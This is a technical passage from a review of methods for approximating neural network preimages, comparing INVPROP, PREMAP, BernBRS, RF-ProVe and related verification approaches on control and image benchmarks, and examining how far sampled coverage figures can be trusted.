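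Computing the smoothed volume for every feature and neuron would take too long. A program could use faster scores to shortlist, for example, two features and two neurons. It would then compute two candidate polytopes for each, eight in total, and keep one pair. It should also divide each expected gain by the time the split takes. Sharing a shortlist between input and ReLU splits would avoid the greedy search that slowed input splitting on Lunarlander. No published experiment tests such a score on ReLU preimages.

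#### Keeping the polytopes disjoint

An input split can follow a ReLU split without causing overlaps, because it only adds a limit on one feature to each new piece. For under-approximations, the order of the splits doesn't affect disjointness. The linear constraints from a ReLU split guarantee the neuron's true sign up to the boundary, even if later input splits let the program compute tighter bounds.

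The order of input and ReLU splits affects how much volume the polytopes lose. For a deep neuron, an input cut before the ReLU split can stabilise earlier neurons and narrow the band, as splitting those neurons first would. If the ReLU split comes first, the program can recover the same volume by recomputing the split neuron's bounds after the input cut.

With DCut's three pieces, the program must instead keep the original planes. If it replaced them with tighter bounds on one piece but not on its neighbour, a gap could open between the two, and an over-approximation could then miss part of the preimage.

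*BernBRS* relaxes the requirement that the pieces be disjoint polytopes. Its inner pieces can include limits on deep neurons, so their boundaries may bend. If the output condition holds on an entire piece, the method repeats the proof without the deep limits and, if this succeeds, stores a larger polytope. These larger polytopes can overlap their neighbours. Their union is still valid, but its volume can't be found by adding the volumes of the pieces and has to be estimated from samples.

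#### Evidence from Bernstein networks

*BernBRS* compares its mixed search on image tests with a method that uses linear relaxation and splits only the input space, with about the same time for each. On one MNIST network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, where each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the mixed search reached an average under-approximation coverage of 0.63 and an over-approximation coverage of about 1.4 in 16 seconds and 400 splits. The input-only method made 8,191 splits, but its under-approximation was empty and its over-approximation had a coverage of about 2, the same as the whole input box.

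Other tests gave similar results. The input-only method produced an empty under-approximation in all 108 runs and returned the whole box as its over-approximation in 105 of them. *BernBRS* performed poorly on wider networks, and its under-approximation coverage averaged between 0.02 and 0.14 on the harder set of networks with 500 neurons per layer.

These results show that a mixed tree can work on images, but they don't show that it works because it mixes splits. BernBRS also uses the output condition to contract boxes, and it can restrict many neurons in one step. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, BernBRS should select neuron splits most of the time under its scoring rule. Separating these effects would require running the same method with only input splits, only neuron splits, and both, preferably on controllers with four to eight inputs, where each kind of split has a realistic chance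 of being selected.

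## Do tighter bounds save more work than more splits?

Clipping tightens ranges with linear constraints the program has already computed. INVPROP applies the output condition earlier, while computing the range of each hidden neuron. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) introduced it for over-approximation on large input boxes, where ordinary neuron ranges are too wide to help much.

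An over-approximation only has to contain the preimage, so its bounds only have to hold for inputs in the preimage. The program can therefore assume the output condition throughout the computation. Kotha and colleagues illustrate this with the network

$$f(x) = \max(x, 0) + \max(x + 1, 0)$$

for inputs from −2 to 2 and outputs from 1 to 1.02. The input box alone gives the first neuron's pre-activation, $x$, a range of −2 to 2. The output condition alone allows any value up to 1.02. But for negative $x$ the output is below 1, and for positive $x$ it is $2x + 1$, so the two conditions together leave only the range from 0 to 0.01.

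### The dual bound for one constraint

Suppose the output region has one inequality, $g(x) \ge 0$, and we want a lower limit for some quantity $q(x)$ on the preimage. This quantity can be an input feature, a weighted sum of features or the pre-activation of a hidden neuron. Since $g(x)$ is non-negative on the preimage, subtracting a non-negative multiple of it cannot raise the value:

$$q(x) \ge q(x) - \gamma\, g(x) \qquad \text{for all } x \in f_C^{-1}(O),\ \gamma \ge 0.$$

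The program can now minimise the right-hand side over the whole box, which gives

$$\min_{x \in f_C^{-1}(O)} q(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\gamma \ge 0}\, \min_{x \in C}\, \big(q(x) - \gamma\, g(x)\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\gamma$ penalises inputs that violate the output condition. Where $g$ is negative, the extra term is positive, so these inputs are less likely to determine the minimum.

The program must still relax the network before it can compute the inner minimum. For a weighted sum of inputs, $q(x) = c^\top x$, let $\overline{g}(x)$ be a linear upper bound on $g$. The lower limit is then the minimum of $c^\top x - \gamma\,\overline{g}(x)$ over the box. This has the same form as the bound in complete clipping, with $\gamma$ in place of $\beta$.

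In the example, the output must be at least 1, so $g(x) = f(x) - 1$. The two chords add up to $5(x+2)/4$, so $\overline{g}(x) = 1.25x + 1.5$. The lower limit on $x$ is the minimum of $(1 - 1.25\gamma)x - 1.5\gamma$ over the box. This limit is −2 for $\gamma = 0$ and rises to −1.2 for $\gamma = 0.8$, where the terms in $x$ cancel. Increasing $\gamma$ further lowers the limit.

For a hidden neuron, the backward pass starts at the output with $-\gamma g$. When it reaches the neuron's layer, it adds the neuron's pre-activation and continues to the input. Terms from $-\gamma g$ and the pre-activation can cancel before the pass relaxes the earlier layers. The program finds an upper bound on the pre-activation by computing a lower bound on its negative.

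Kotha and colleagues derive these bounds from an exact mixed-integer program, which they relax to a linear program and then replace with its dual. Gradient ascent can tune the dual's multipliers together with the slopes of the lower lines, so the method needs no linear programming solver. Each output inequality has its own multiplier $\gamma$. Any $\gamma \ge 0$ gives a valid bound, and $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary one.

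### Repeated passes and their cost

In ordinary bound propagation, a neuron's range depends only on earlier layers, so one sweep from input to output is enough. With INVPROP, the range also depends on later layers, so a narrower range anywhere can tighten the relaxation everywhere else. The program therefore has to sweep through the layers repeatedly.

The table shows this for the example, if each round uses the ranges from the round before.

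| Round | Range of $x$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | −1.2 to 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.0137 to 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.0041 to 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.0017 to 0.01 |

The upper limit is exact after one round. The lower limit approaches 0, with its distance roughly halving in each later round.

INVPROP starts each sweep at the last hidden layer and works towards the input. In one control problem, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated sweeps narrowed the ranges in one hidden layer by two orders of magnitude and reduced the volume of the over-approximation by four orders of magnitude.

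The amount of computation grows quadratically with depth when the program refines every hidden layer. In a network with $L$ layers, each refinement requires a pass through all $L$ layers, because the output condition applies at one end of the network and the input box at the other. Refining the hidden layers and the input takes $L$ such passes, so each sweep takes $L^2$ layer steps, or 441 for a network with 21 layers.

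Both the INVPROP and PREMAP papers contrast this with linear growth for ordinary propagation. That comparison holds only if the hidden ranges stay fixed or come from a method that needs less computation. Computing each layer's range with its own ordinary backward pass would take $1 + 2 + \dots + 21 = 231$ steps, a total that also grows quadratically. INVPROP's repeated sweeps may therefore matter as much as the length of each pass.

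Kotha and colleagues suggest applying the output condition only to layers near the output. For control problems that extend over several time steps, they also reuse ranges from the previous step.

### From bounding planes to an approximation

To build an over-approximation, the user chooses directions $c_1, \dots, c_m$. INVPROP computes a lower limit $b_k$ for each $c_k^\top x$ on the preimage, and the resulting half-spaces form the polytope

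$$\{x \in C : c_k^\top x \ge b_k \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, m\}.$$

A PREMAP polytope has at most one face per output inequality, apart from the sides of the box. INVPROP can add as many faces as the user wants. The hidden ranges don't depend on the planes' directions, so the program can compute them once for all the planes. In two dimensions, Kotha and colleagues use 40 planes, each rotated by 9 degrees from the last. When a network has many inputs, they recommend a box, which needs two planes per input.

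However tight the bounds are, this polytope cannot be smaller than the preimage's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the preimage. INVPROP can avoid this limit by splitting the input box along features and taking the union of the resulting polytopes. Kotha and colleagues chose input splitting because it gave the largest gains in their experiments, but they did not develop a rule like PREMAP's for choosing the most useful split.

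An under-approximation has to come from the complement. For each of the $K$ output inequalities, the program computes a set $U_i$ that over-approximates the inputs violating it, and then keeps

$$C \setminus (U_1 \cup \dots \cup U_K).$$

Kotha and colleagues did not design INVPROP for this use, and it takes a separate computation for each inequality.

### Backward reachability: tighter bounds without splits

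Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on two controlled systems, looking for every state from which the system could reach an obstacle. The first is a double integrator with a position and a velocity, and they computed its preimages from one to ten time steps back. The second is a quadrotor with three position and three velocity variables, for which they bounded the possible positions one step before a collision.

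"Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages" compared INVPROP with ReBreach-LP, which uses linear programs and was the leading available method at the time. The double integrator results are coverages, while the quadrotor results are bounding box volumes.

| System | Method | Splitting | Result | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | ReBreach-LP | yes | coverage 4,021 | 42.9 |
| | INVPROP | no | coverage 1.46 | 17.9 |
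| Quadrotor | ReBreach-LP | no | volume 64 | 11.8 |
| | ReBreach-LP | 15,625 pieces | volume 0.064 | 662.2 |
| | INVPROP | no | volume 0.0000249 | 213.8 |

On the quadrotor, ReBreach-LP divided the output region, rather than the input box, into 15,625 pieces. This reduced the volume by a factor of 1,000, but INVPROP reduced it much further without splitting, in about a third of the time. The paper's text describes INVPROP's box as 257 times smaller than the best alternative, but the volumes in its table imply a factor of about 2,570.

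These problems suit INVPROP. Ten steps of the double integrator form a 21-layer network, so looseness in the ranges can compound over many layers. The obstacle is also small compared with the state space, so assuming that the system reaches it excludes most inputs.

### Outlier detection: splits that better bounds cannot replace

The next test shows the opposite effect. Kotha and colleagues trained a network on two separate clusters of points in the plane, with an extra output score for points outside both clusters. They wanted to find all the inputs for which one of the two cluster scores is higher than the outlier score. This condition is not a list of linear inequalities, because it contains a maximum. They added a ReLU layer that computes the maximum as

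$$\max(y_1, y_2) = \max(y_1 - y_2, 0) + y_2.$$

As a baseline, they solved the exact mixed-integer program for the same 40 directions.

| Method | Pieces | Coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 1 | 1.47 | 1,562.3 |
| INVPROP | 1 | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| INVPROP | 4 | 1.14 | 12.0 |

The exact program finds the best possible plane in every direction, so 1.47 is close to the limit for any convex over-approximation. Tighter bounds on the undivided square therefore could not have reached 1.14. Splitting the square into quadrants achieved this figure because each quadrant contained a simpler part of the preimage.

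*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* repeats this test with PREMAP2, which reached an over-approximation coverage of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds on a CPU alone. INVPROP's published time of 12.0 seconds was measured with a graphics card. The tests used different machines and software, so the times are not a precise comparison of the two methods' speed. PREMAP2 also computed an under-approximation with coverage 0.9 in 6.9 seconds, providing a set of certified non-outliers.

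### Smaller gains in robustness verification

INVPROP can also help an ordinary verifier. To prove that a perturbed image keeps its label, the verifier assumes that the label changes and tightens the neuron ranges under this assumption. If the assumption turns out to be impossible, the image keeps its label.

Kotha and colleagues added this step to α,β-CROWN and tested it on four MNIST networks, with 50 images per network and a limit of five minutes per image. The number of verified images rose from 149 to 154 out of 200. Average time fell on three networks, from 5.4 seconds to 1.0 in the best case, but rose from 6.7 to 8.7 seconds on the fourth. DeepSRGR, an earlier method that also uses the output condition but relies on a linear programming solver, verified 133 images and took between 781 and 8,960 seconds on average.

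Another test used a version of the object detector YOLO with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. Of 464 cases, α,β-CROWN could verify 348 without tightening any hidden ranges. It verified 48 of the remaining 116, and applying INVPROP to the last two hidden layers added six more. INVPROP can therefore run on large networks, but the gain here is much smaller than the thousandfold improvements in the control tests. This is probably because robustness tests start with small input regions, where ordinary ranges are already much tighter.

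### INVPROP against PREMAP

The PREMAP paper reports two comparisons. Huan Zhang co-authored both PREMAP and INVPROP. The first comparison used the parking network with 20 hidden neurons and a version of INVPROP from October 2023. The figures are averages over the four lots.

| Approximation | Method | Coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under | INVPROP, through the complement | 0.909 | 2.40 |
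| | PREMAP | 0.945 | 1.12 |
| Over | INVPROP | 1.059 | 0.84 |
| | PREMAP | 1.081 | 1.15 |

INVPROP computed a tighter over-approximation than PREMAP for every lot, and in less time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to INVPROP's use of the output condition, which reduces the number of splits needed. PREMAP did better on under-approximation. Both methods finished within a few seconds, so this task is a weak test of how they scale.

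The second comparison used the three controllers and a newer version of INVPROP, which is built into the auto-LiRPA software and supports both kinds of approximation.

| Controller | Method | Under: polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) | Over: polytopes | Coverage | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | INVPROP | 81 | 0.760 | 19.8 | 196 | 1.119 | 224.7 |
| | PREMAP | 25 | 0.766 | 13.3 | 8 | 1.242 | 5.8 |
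| Lunarlander | INVPROP | 256 | 0.756 | 325.2 | 221 | 1.378 | 358.4 |
| | PREMAP | 12 | 0.759 | 8.1 | 90 | 1.247 | 50.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | INVPROP | 295 | 0.441 | 360.7 | 205 | 1.876 | 361.2 |
| | PREMAP | 20 | 0.765 | 12.7 | 13 | 1.232 | 8.8 |

PREMAP was faster than INVPROP in all six cases. Zhang and colleagues describe PREMAP's precision as superior on every controller, but INVPROP's over-approximation for Cartpole was tighter, with a coverage of 1.119 against 1.242. INVPROP took 39 times as long to produce it and used many more polytopes. PREMAP's usual target for these controllers is 1.25, so the result doesn't show how long PREMAP would have needed to reach 1.119.

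INVPROP took at most about three times as long per polytope as PREMAP. In five of the six cases, the time difference came mostly from the number of polytopes. On the Dubinsrejoin under-approximation, for example, INVPROP took about twice as long per polytope and produced 15 times as many, yet covered less of the preimage.

Both methods split the input here, but PREMAP uses rules to choose subregions and features, while the other method tightens bounds on less carefully chosen pieces. Zhang and colleagues credit those rules for PREMAP's advantage. Because both methods split, the experiment does not compare tighter bounds with splitting itself. Measuring the effect of the output condition separately would require running PREMAP's loop on the same regions with and without that condition.

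### Could one method use both?

Zhang and colleagues propose combining the two methods as future work, with PREMAP choosing the splits and INVPROP tightening the bounds on each piece. This is straightforward for over-approximations, because INVPROP's tightening never excludes a preimage point. To limit computation, a program could choose the split with ordinary bounds and apply INVPROP only to the two new pieces.

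Under-approximations need more care, because INVPROP's neuron ranges may be wrong for inputs outside the preimage. Let both inputs run from −1 to 1, and let

$$g(x) = -\max(x_1 + x_2,\, 0).$$

The preimage of $g(x) \ge 0$ is the half of the square where $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. Assuming $g(x) \ge 0$, INVPROP can prove the neuron is inactive, so the lower bound on $g$ becomes 0 everywhere. PREMAP's usual rule would then accept the whole square, including the point $(1, 1)$, where $g$ is −2.

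A simple check can prevent this error when PREMAP splits on inputs. The points of a subregion where every lower bound is strictly positive form a polytope, and if one of them belongs to the preimage, they all do. If a line segment from that point to another point in the polytope left the preimage, some $g_i$ would be 0 at the last preimage point before the exit. The lower bound on $g_i$ is valid there, so it could not be positive. This is impossible because the polytope is convex, so every lower bound is positive along the whole segment. The program therefore needs to run the network on only one point of each polytope, and it can discard the polytope if that point is outside the preimage.

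No published work appears to have tested the combination on ReLU preimages. The closest methods are *BernBRS*, for polynomial activations, and the clipping method of Zhou and colleagues, for ordinary verification. When there are many unstable neurons, Zhou and colleagues apply complete clipping only to those with the highest BaBSR scores. Selecting neurons the same way could make INVPROP's refinement fast enough to use inside PREMAP's loop.

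## How far can a reported coverage figure be trusted?

In a result such as "15 polytopes with a coverage of 0.908", the linear bounds guarantee that every point in every polytope gives an output in $O$. The coverage figure means that the polytopes fill 90.8% of the preimage, and it is usually an estimate from random samples. An error in this estimate doesn't make any polytope invalid, but it can mislead anyone who uses the figure to compare methods or to decide whether a network is good enough.

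### Sampling error

To estimate the coverage of an under-approximation, a program can draw random points from the input box, run the network on each, and keep the points that belong to the preimage. The estimate is the share of these points that also lie in a polytope. If $n$ points belong to the preimage and the true coverage is $c$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{n}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ samples and a true coverage of $c = 0.9$, the standard error $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$ is 0.003, so the estimate falls between 0.894 and 0.906 about 95% of the time. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so for the same $n$ and $c$, sampling is as accurate for a network that takes a 784-pixel image as for one with two inputs.

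Only sampled points that fall in the preimage count toward the sample size in the formula. If the preimage fills a tenth of the box, 10,000 draws leave about 1,000 such points, and the standard error for a coverage of 0.9 rises to 0.0095. The error is larger still if the program estimates the two volumes from separate samples. With 10,000 draws, the estimated volume of that preimage has a relative error of about 3%, which alone can shift a coverage of 0.9 by 0.027.

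If a reported coverage of 100% rests on 10,000 preimage points, the polytopes miss less than 0.03% of the preimage, at 95% confidence.

These figures are based on the assumption that the samples are independent of the polytopes, which two features of the refinement loop weaken. First, the loop stops as soon as the estimate passes the target, so it is more likely to stop when the estimate happens to be too high. This may matter for the many runs that Zhang and colleagues report at 0.750 or 0.751 for a target of 0.75, although the effect should be small with thousands of samples. Second, in the pseudocode of *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, PREMAP2 tunes each polytope's slopes to include as many sample points as possible and then uses the same points to estimate the polytope's volume, so the estimate is likely to be too high, especially in subregions with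 few samples.

PREMAP2 can also report confidence intervals for the preimage's volume, but these don't correct a bias in the estimated volume of the polytopes. Drawing a fresh set of points from the original input box after the run would avoid both problems. The program would run the network on each point, use the input limits or neuron signs to find the subregion containing the point, and check whether the point satisfies that subregion's inequalities.

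### When the samples run out

Ten balanced splits in a row leave only about ten of 10,000 samples in each subregion. The coverage estimates for individual subregions become much noisier, but the total estimate doesn't, because it still uses all 10,000. If a subregion has ten preimage points and half of them lie in the polytope, the estimated coverage of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.16, so the program may choose the wrong subregion to split next. Even if all ten points lie in the polytope, the polytope could still miss up to 26% of the preimage in that subregion, at 95% confidence.

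ReLU splits add another source of error because the share of a region on each side of a neuron usually has to be estimated from samples, whereas an input cut halves a box's volume exactly. If each estimate uses 1,000 samples and the true share is one half, its relative error is about 3%. After ten splits, the errors combine to about 10% for a single piece. Errors in neighbouring pieces partly cancel because the shares of the two sides must add up to 1.

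PREMAP2 starts with five times the usual number of samples, since drawing points from a box takes little time. When a subregion later has too few samples, PREMAP2 first tries rejection sampling, which draws new points and keeps those that give the split neurons the required signs. After ten balanced splits, only about one point in 1,024 from the original box would qualify, so 1,000 new samples would take about a million draws.

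The next method, hit-and-run sampling, searches a smaller region, a polytope that is defined by linear bounds on the split neurons and contains the whole subregion.

1. Start from a known sample inside the polytope.
2. Choose a random direction and find where the line through the point leaves the polytope on each side.
3. Move to a random point on that line segment.
4. Repeat for several steps before recording a sample, because consecutive points are close together.
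5. Discard recorded points whose split neurons have the wrong signs.

The last step is necessary because the polytope can be larger than the subregion. For example, the neuron $z = x_2 - \max(x_1, 0)$ from the discussion of bent boundaries, with both inputs between −1 and 1, is positive on a subregion with an area of 1.5. Requiring its linear upper bound $x_2 - x_1/2$ to be at least 0 gives a polytope with an area of 2. About 75% of points drawn uniformly from the polytope would therefore lie in the subregion, compared with 37.5% of points drawn from the whole box. A horizontal step from $(0, 0.5)$ can end anywhere between $x_1 = -1$ and $x_1 = 1$, but the program has to discard points with $x_1 > 0.5$.

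Resampling also makes it safer for PREMAP2 to drop the side of a split that contains no samples. With only ten samples, that side could still hold up to 26% of the subregion, but with 10,000 the limit is 0.03%. PREMAP2 therefore adds samples before it checks whether a side can be dropped. Dropping a side never makes an under-approximation invalid, but it can inflate the coverage estimate, because the dropped part no longer counts towards the preimage's volume.

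### Proving that a share of the inputs is correct

For some purposes, an estimate isn't enough. Quantitative verification asks for a proof that at least a share $p$ of an input region $I$ gives an output in $O$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(f_I^{-1}(O))}{\mathrm{vol}(I)} \ge p.$$

It is easier to prove that at least a fraction $p$ of an input region $I$ satisfies the output property than to prove a coverage figure, because the denominator is the volume of a known region instead of the unknown preimage. Zhang and colleagues run their refinement loop with a target volume of $p \cdot \mathrm{vol}(I)$. The loop returns "true" if the disjoint polytopes reach this volume, "false" if the polytopes still fall short after every unstable neuron has been split, and "unknown" if it reaches its iteration limit first.

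According to two propositions in the paper, this procedure is sound with input splitting, meaning that the property holds whenever the answer is "true". With ReLU splitting on a piecewise linear network, it is both sound and complete, so it also eventually reaches a correct answer on every problem if there is no iteration limit.

The method is sound because the polytopes lie inside the preimage and don't overlap, so the preimage's volume is at least their total volume. It is complete because, as noted earlier, the bounds are exact once the program has split every unstable neuron, so a total below the target then proves that the property is false. Bent boundaries don't prevent this, because every pre-activation is linear on a piece where all the neuron signs are fixed.

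Input splitting has no such final stage, and an under-approximation can be smaller than the target even when the preimage is not. An over-approximation can settle these cases, because if it is smaller than the target, the preimage is too, and the property is false. BaB-prob uses lower and upper bounds in this way.

Both proofs assume that the polytope volumes are exact. But the published algorithm calls a function named EstimateVolume, and elsewhere in the paper Zhang and colleagues estimate volumes by sampling. They describe their guarantees as exact and say that they compute the volume of each polytope, but they don't name a method. Whether the volumes are exact or estimated matters for the three properties they verified, all with $p = 0.9$.

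| Task | Required action | Polytopes | Share covered | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | "clear of conflict" | 6 | 90.8% | 5.6 |
| Cartpole | push left | 11 | 90.0% | 12.1 |
| Lunarlander | fire main engine | 120 | 90.0% | 429.5 |

If these shares came from 10,000 samples, the VCAS result would be nearly three standard errors above the target. The other two would have almost no margin, so their polytopes' true share could easily be slightly below 90%. The Lunarlander run took 3.6 seconds per polytope, compared with about 0.8 in the coverage test on the widest region. Exact volume computation could explain the extra time, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how long each step took.

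Computing exact volumes is realistic for problems this small. Cartpole has one output inequality, so with input splitting each polytope is a box cut by a single half-space. A closed formula gives its volume as a sum with one term per corner of the box, which means 16 terms for four inputs but $2^{784}$ for a 784-pixel image.

Without exact volumes, this kind of verification loses much of its purpose. If a statistical answer is acceptable, a user can run the network on random inputs and count the correct outputs, without computing any polytopes. This is faster and estimates the preimage's full share, not just the part the polytopes cover. The polytopes would still show where the output is guaranteed to be correct.

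Exact volumes could also turn coverage itself into a proven figure. The preimage is no larger than an over-approximation, so

$$\text{coverage of the under-approximation} \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{vol}(\text{under-approximation})}{\mathrm{vol}(\text{over-approximation})}.$$

The ratio of the under-approximation's volume to the over-approximation's would guarantee a coverage of about 0.87 for parking, where PREMAP's average coverages are 0.945 and 1.081. For the controllers, where the usual targets are 0.75 and 1.25, it would guarantee about 0.60. Zhang and colleagues computed both kinds of approximation but don't report this ratio.

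### Why better programming is not enough

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) studied the exact version of the problem, counting all the inputs that violate a property. They divided the input space into a finite grid and proved that this task is #P-complete, which is the basis for the #P-hardness mentioned at the start. The proof uses a known construction that turns a logical formula into a network with exactly one violating input for each solution of the formula.

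The exact algorithm uses input splitting. It uses a standard verifier to check whether a region contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If the region contains both, the algorithm halves it and repeats the checks. In an example with two inputs and a grid spacing of 0.01, it finds that 8,951 of 10,201 points (87.7%) violate the property. The algorithm cannot handle even moderately large networks.

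The theorem concerns points on a grid, and isolated points have no volume, so it doesn't apply directly to coverage. But computing exact volumes is also hard. In high dimensions, computing the volume of a box cut by one half-space is #P-hard. Even a network with no hidden neurons can have such a preimage, which is a single polytope and needs no splits.

High coverage can also require a very large number of polytopes, even for a small network. For example, a network with $2d$ hidden neurons can compute $y_i = |x_i|$ for $d$ inputs that each range from −1 to 1. If every $y_i$ must be at least 1/2, the preimage consists of $2^d$ separate cubes, one in each corner of the input box. Polytopes are convex, so each one inside the preimage lies in a single cube and covers at most $1/2^d$ of the preimage. With 20 inputs and 40 neurons, a coverage of 0.9 requires at least 943,719 polytopes, whichever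 splits the program uses.

Sampling also fails on this network. The preimage fills about a millionth of the box, so 10,000 random points would probably all miss it and give no coverage estimate. Yet its volume is easy to calculate by hand, despite the enormous number of polytopes, because they are all cubes of the same size. Even a single polytope's volume can be hard to compute, so the number of polytopes does not by itself determine the difficulty.

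Marzari and colleagues also propose CountingProVe, a randomised method that gives a lower bound on the share of violating inputs. The bound holds with a known probability. The method repeatedly splits the region so that each half should contain about half of the violations, and keeps one half at random. When the region is small enough, it counts the violations exactly and scales the count up to the full region. It repeats this process several times, applies a safety factor and keeps the lowest result.

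### Accepting a small share of wrong inputs

RF-ProVe, the statistical method that Marzari and colleagues proposed in 2025, describes the preimage with boxes. It adapts random forests, which combine many decision trees.

The program first runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and records which ones belong to the preimage. It then trains many small decision trees to separate the two groups. Each tree cuts the input space along one feature at a time, up to five cuts deep, so the end of each branch is a box. The program selects the boxes that contain only preimage points, but a box with few points may look pure by chance. For most boxes it therefore draws

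$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

new points and rejects the box if any of them lies outside the preimage. With $R = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this takes 1,379 points. If less than 99.5% of the box belonged to the preimage, the chance that all 1,379 points did would be below 0.001. The test needs no knowledge of the network's structure, so depth and unstable neurons don't affect it.

#### What the guarantee covers

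The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. A run can test many boxes, which raises the chance that at least one impure box passes. Marzari and colleagues give a total of under 1.5 million samples for 1,024 boxes, which matches 1,379 per box with no correction for the number of tests. Making the guarantee hold for all 1,024 boxes at once would take about 2,760 samples per box, only about twice as many.

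Two other details weaken the guarantee. The program skips the new draw if a box already contains at least $n$ training points, but the tree selected that box because those points were all in the preimage, so they aren't an independent test. The boxes can also overlap. If two boxes share almost all their volume, and wrong inputs make up 0.5% of each box, all in the thin strip outside the other, then almost 1% of their union is wrong inputs. The proof adds the volumes of the boxes as if they were disjoint, so it doesn't cover this case.

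Marzari and colleagues criticise sound methods such as PREMAP for having no theoretical bound on coverage. Their own theorem does give one, but under strong assumptions. The preimage must be a union of disjoint boxes, each at least $k$ times as wide in every direction as a chosen resolution $\xi$. With $N$ inputs, the method then covers at least

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^N$$

of the preimage. For trees of depth 5, the resolution is 1/32 of the input range, so $k$ is at most 32. With eight inputs, the theorem therefore can't guarantee more than 60% coverage, even if the preimage fills the entire input region.

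The theorem also requires more than $n/\xi^N$ training samples, which is about 45 million for the three varying inputs of VCAS and more than $10^{15}$ for eight inputs, far above the 20,000 used. RF-ProVe's reported coverages come from 10,000 random points, the same number used for PREMAP in this comparison. They are as reliable as PREMAP's, but the theorem doesn't support them.

#### Results against PREMAP

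| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrong inputs | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656.5 |
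| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

RF-ProVe was faster on every task and needed fewer pieces on all the controllers. The largest difference was on Dubinsrejoin, where PREMAP used 1,002 polytopes and still missed the 90% target. RF-ProVe reached the target with 136 boxes, even though boxes are less flexible than polytopes. This suggests that PREMAP needs so many pieces there mainly because its bounds are loose, and that the preimage has a fairly simple shape.

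Testing the boxes with new points reduced the share of wrong inputs from 3.5% to 0.3% on Lunarlander and from 3.4% to 0.3% on Dubinsrejoin. It made little difference on the third controller, Cartpole, where the share was only 0.39% without the test.

Whether 0.3% is acceptable depends on how the inputs arise. The guarantee applies to uniformly random points, but a controller may return to the same states repeatedly, and an attacker can search for the wrong inputs. PREMAP's polytopes remain valid in both cases. One could also run a sound verifier on each of RF-ProVe's boxes and keep or subdivide the box depending on the result. Marzari and colleagues mention combining their method with other verification tools as future work, but haven't tested it.

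### Approximate regions as a guide for training

An approximate preimage can be useful without a reliable coverage figure if a later step checks the result. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, from October 2026, applies the random-forest approach in this way. Its safety certificate is a network $V$ that marks a state $x$ as safe when $V(x) \le 0$. Every marked state must satisfy the safety limits and lead to a next state that is also marked as safe. The marked states that break either rule form a preimage, which must be empty for the certificate to be valid.

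The training program approximates this preimage with boxes, samples states from them, and checks each state against the two rules. It trains the network on the states that break a rule and discards the rest, so a box with many states that break neither rule only wastes some samples. Once the program finds no violations for a set number of steps, an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming checks the entire state space. The final guarantee comes from this solver, so an error in the estimated coverage can't make an invalid certificate pass.

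The paper compares this method with a gradient-based search for individual violations, which uses the same solver at the end. The table gives the share of truly safe states that the certificate marks as safe, averaged over three random initialisations.

| Task | State variables | Gradient search: safe states found | Time (s) | Enumeration: safe states found | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 | 97.4% | 108 |
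| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 | 94.6% | 1,287 |
| RoboRacer | 4 | none in 150 minutes | – | 61.6% | 1,729 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 | 45.0% | 1,970 |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 | 69.9% | 1,732 |

Enumeration reduced the average time on every task, by 51 to 78% where both methods finished. The size of this reduction is uncertain because gradient search times varied widely between runs, and on Robot Arm their standard deviation exceeded their average. The certified region grew substantially only on Robot Arm. It was slightly smaller on Cart Pole, where boxes fit the curved boundary of the unsafe region poorly, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

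Another test replaced the boxes with uniform random sampling and left the rest of training unchanged. On Pendulum, random sampling needed 1,934 training steps on average, compared with 1,563 for enumeration. On Robot Arm, random sampling produced no verified certificate within 5,000 steps, while enumeration took 2,129. The boxes therefore helped find violations that random points rarely hit.

The exact solver checks the certificate against a neural network model of the system's dynamics. The safety proof assumes that this model matches the real system throughout the certified region when the backup controller is active, and the solver can't check that assumption.
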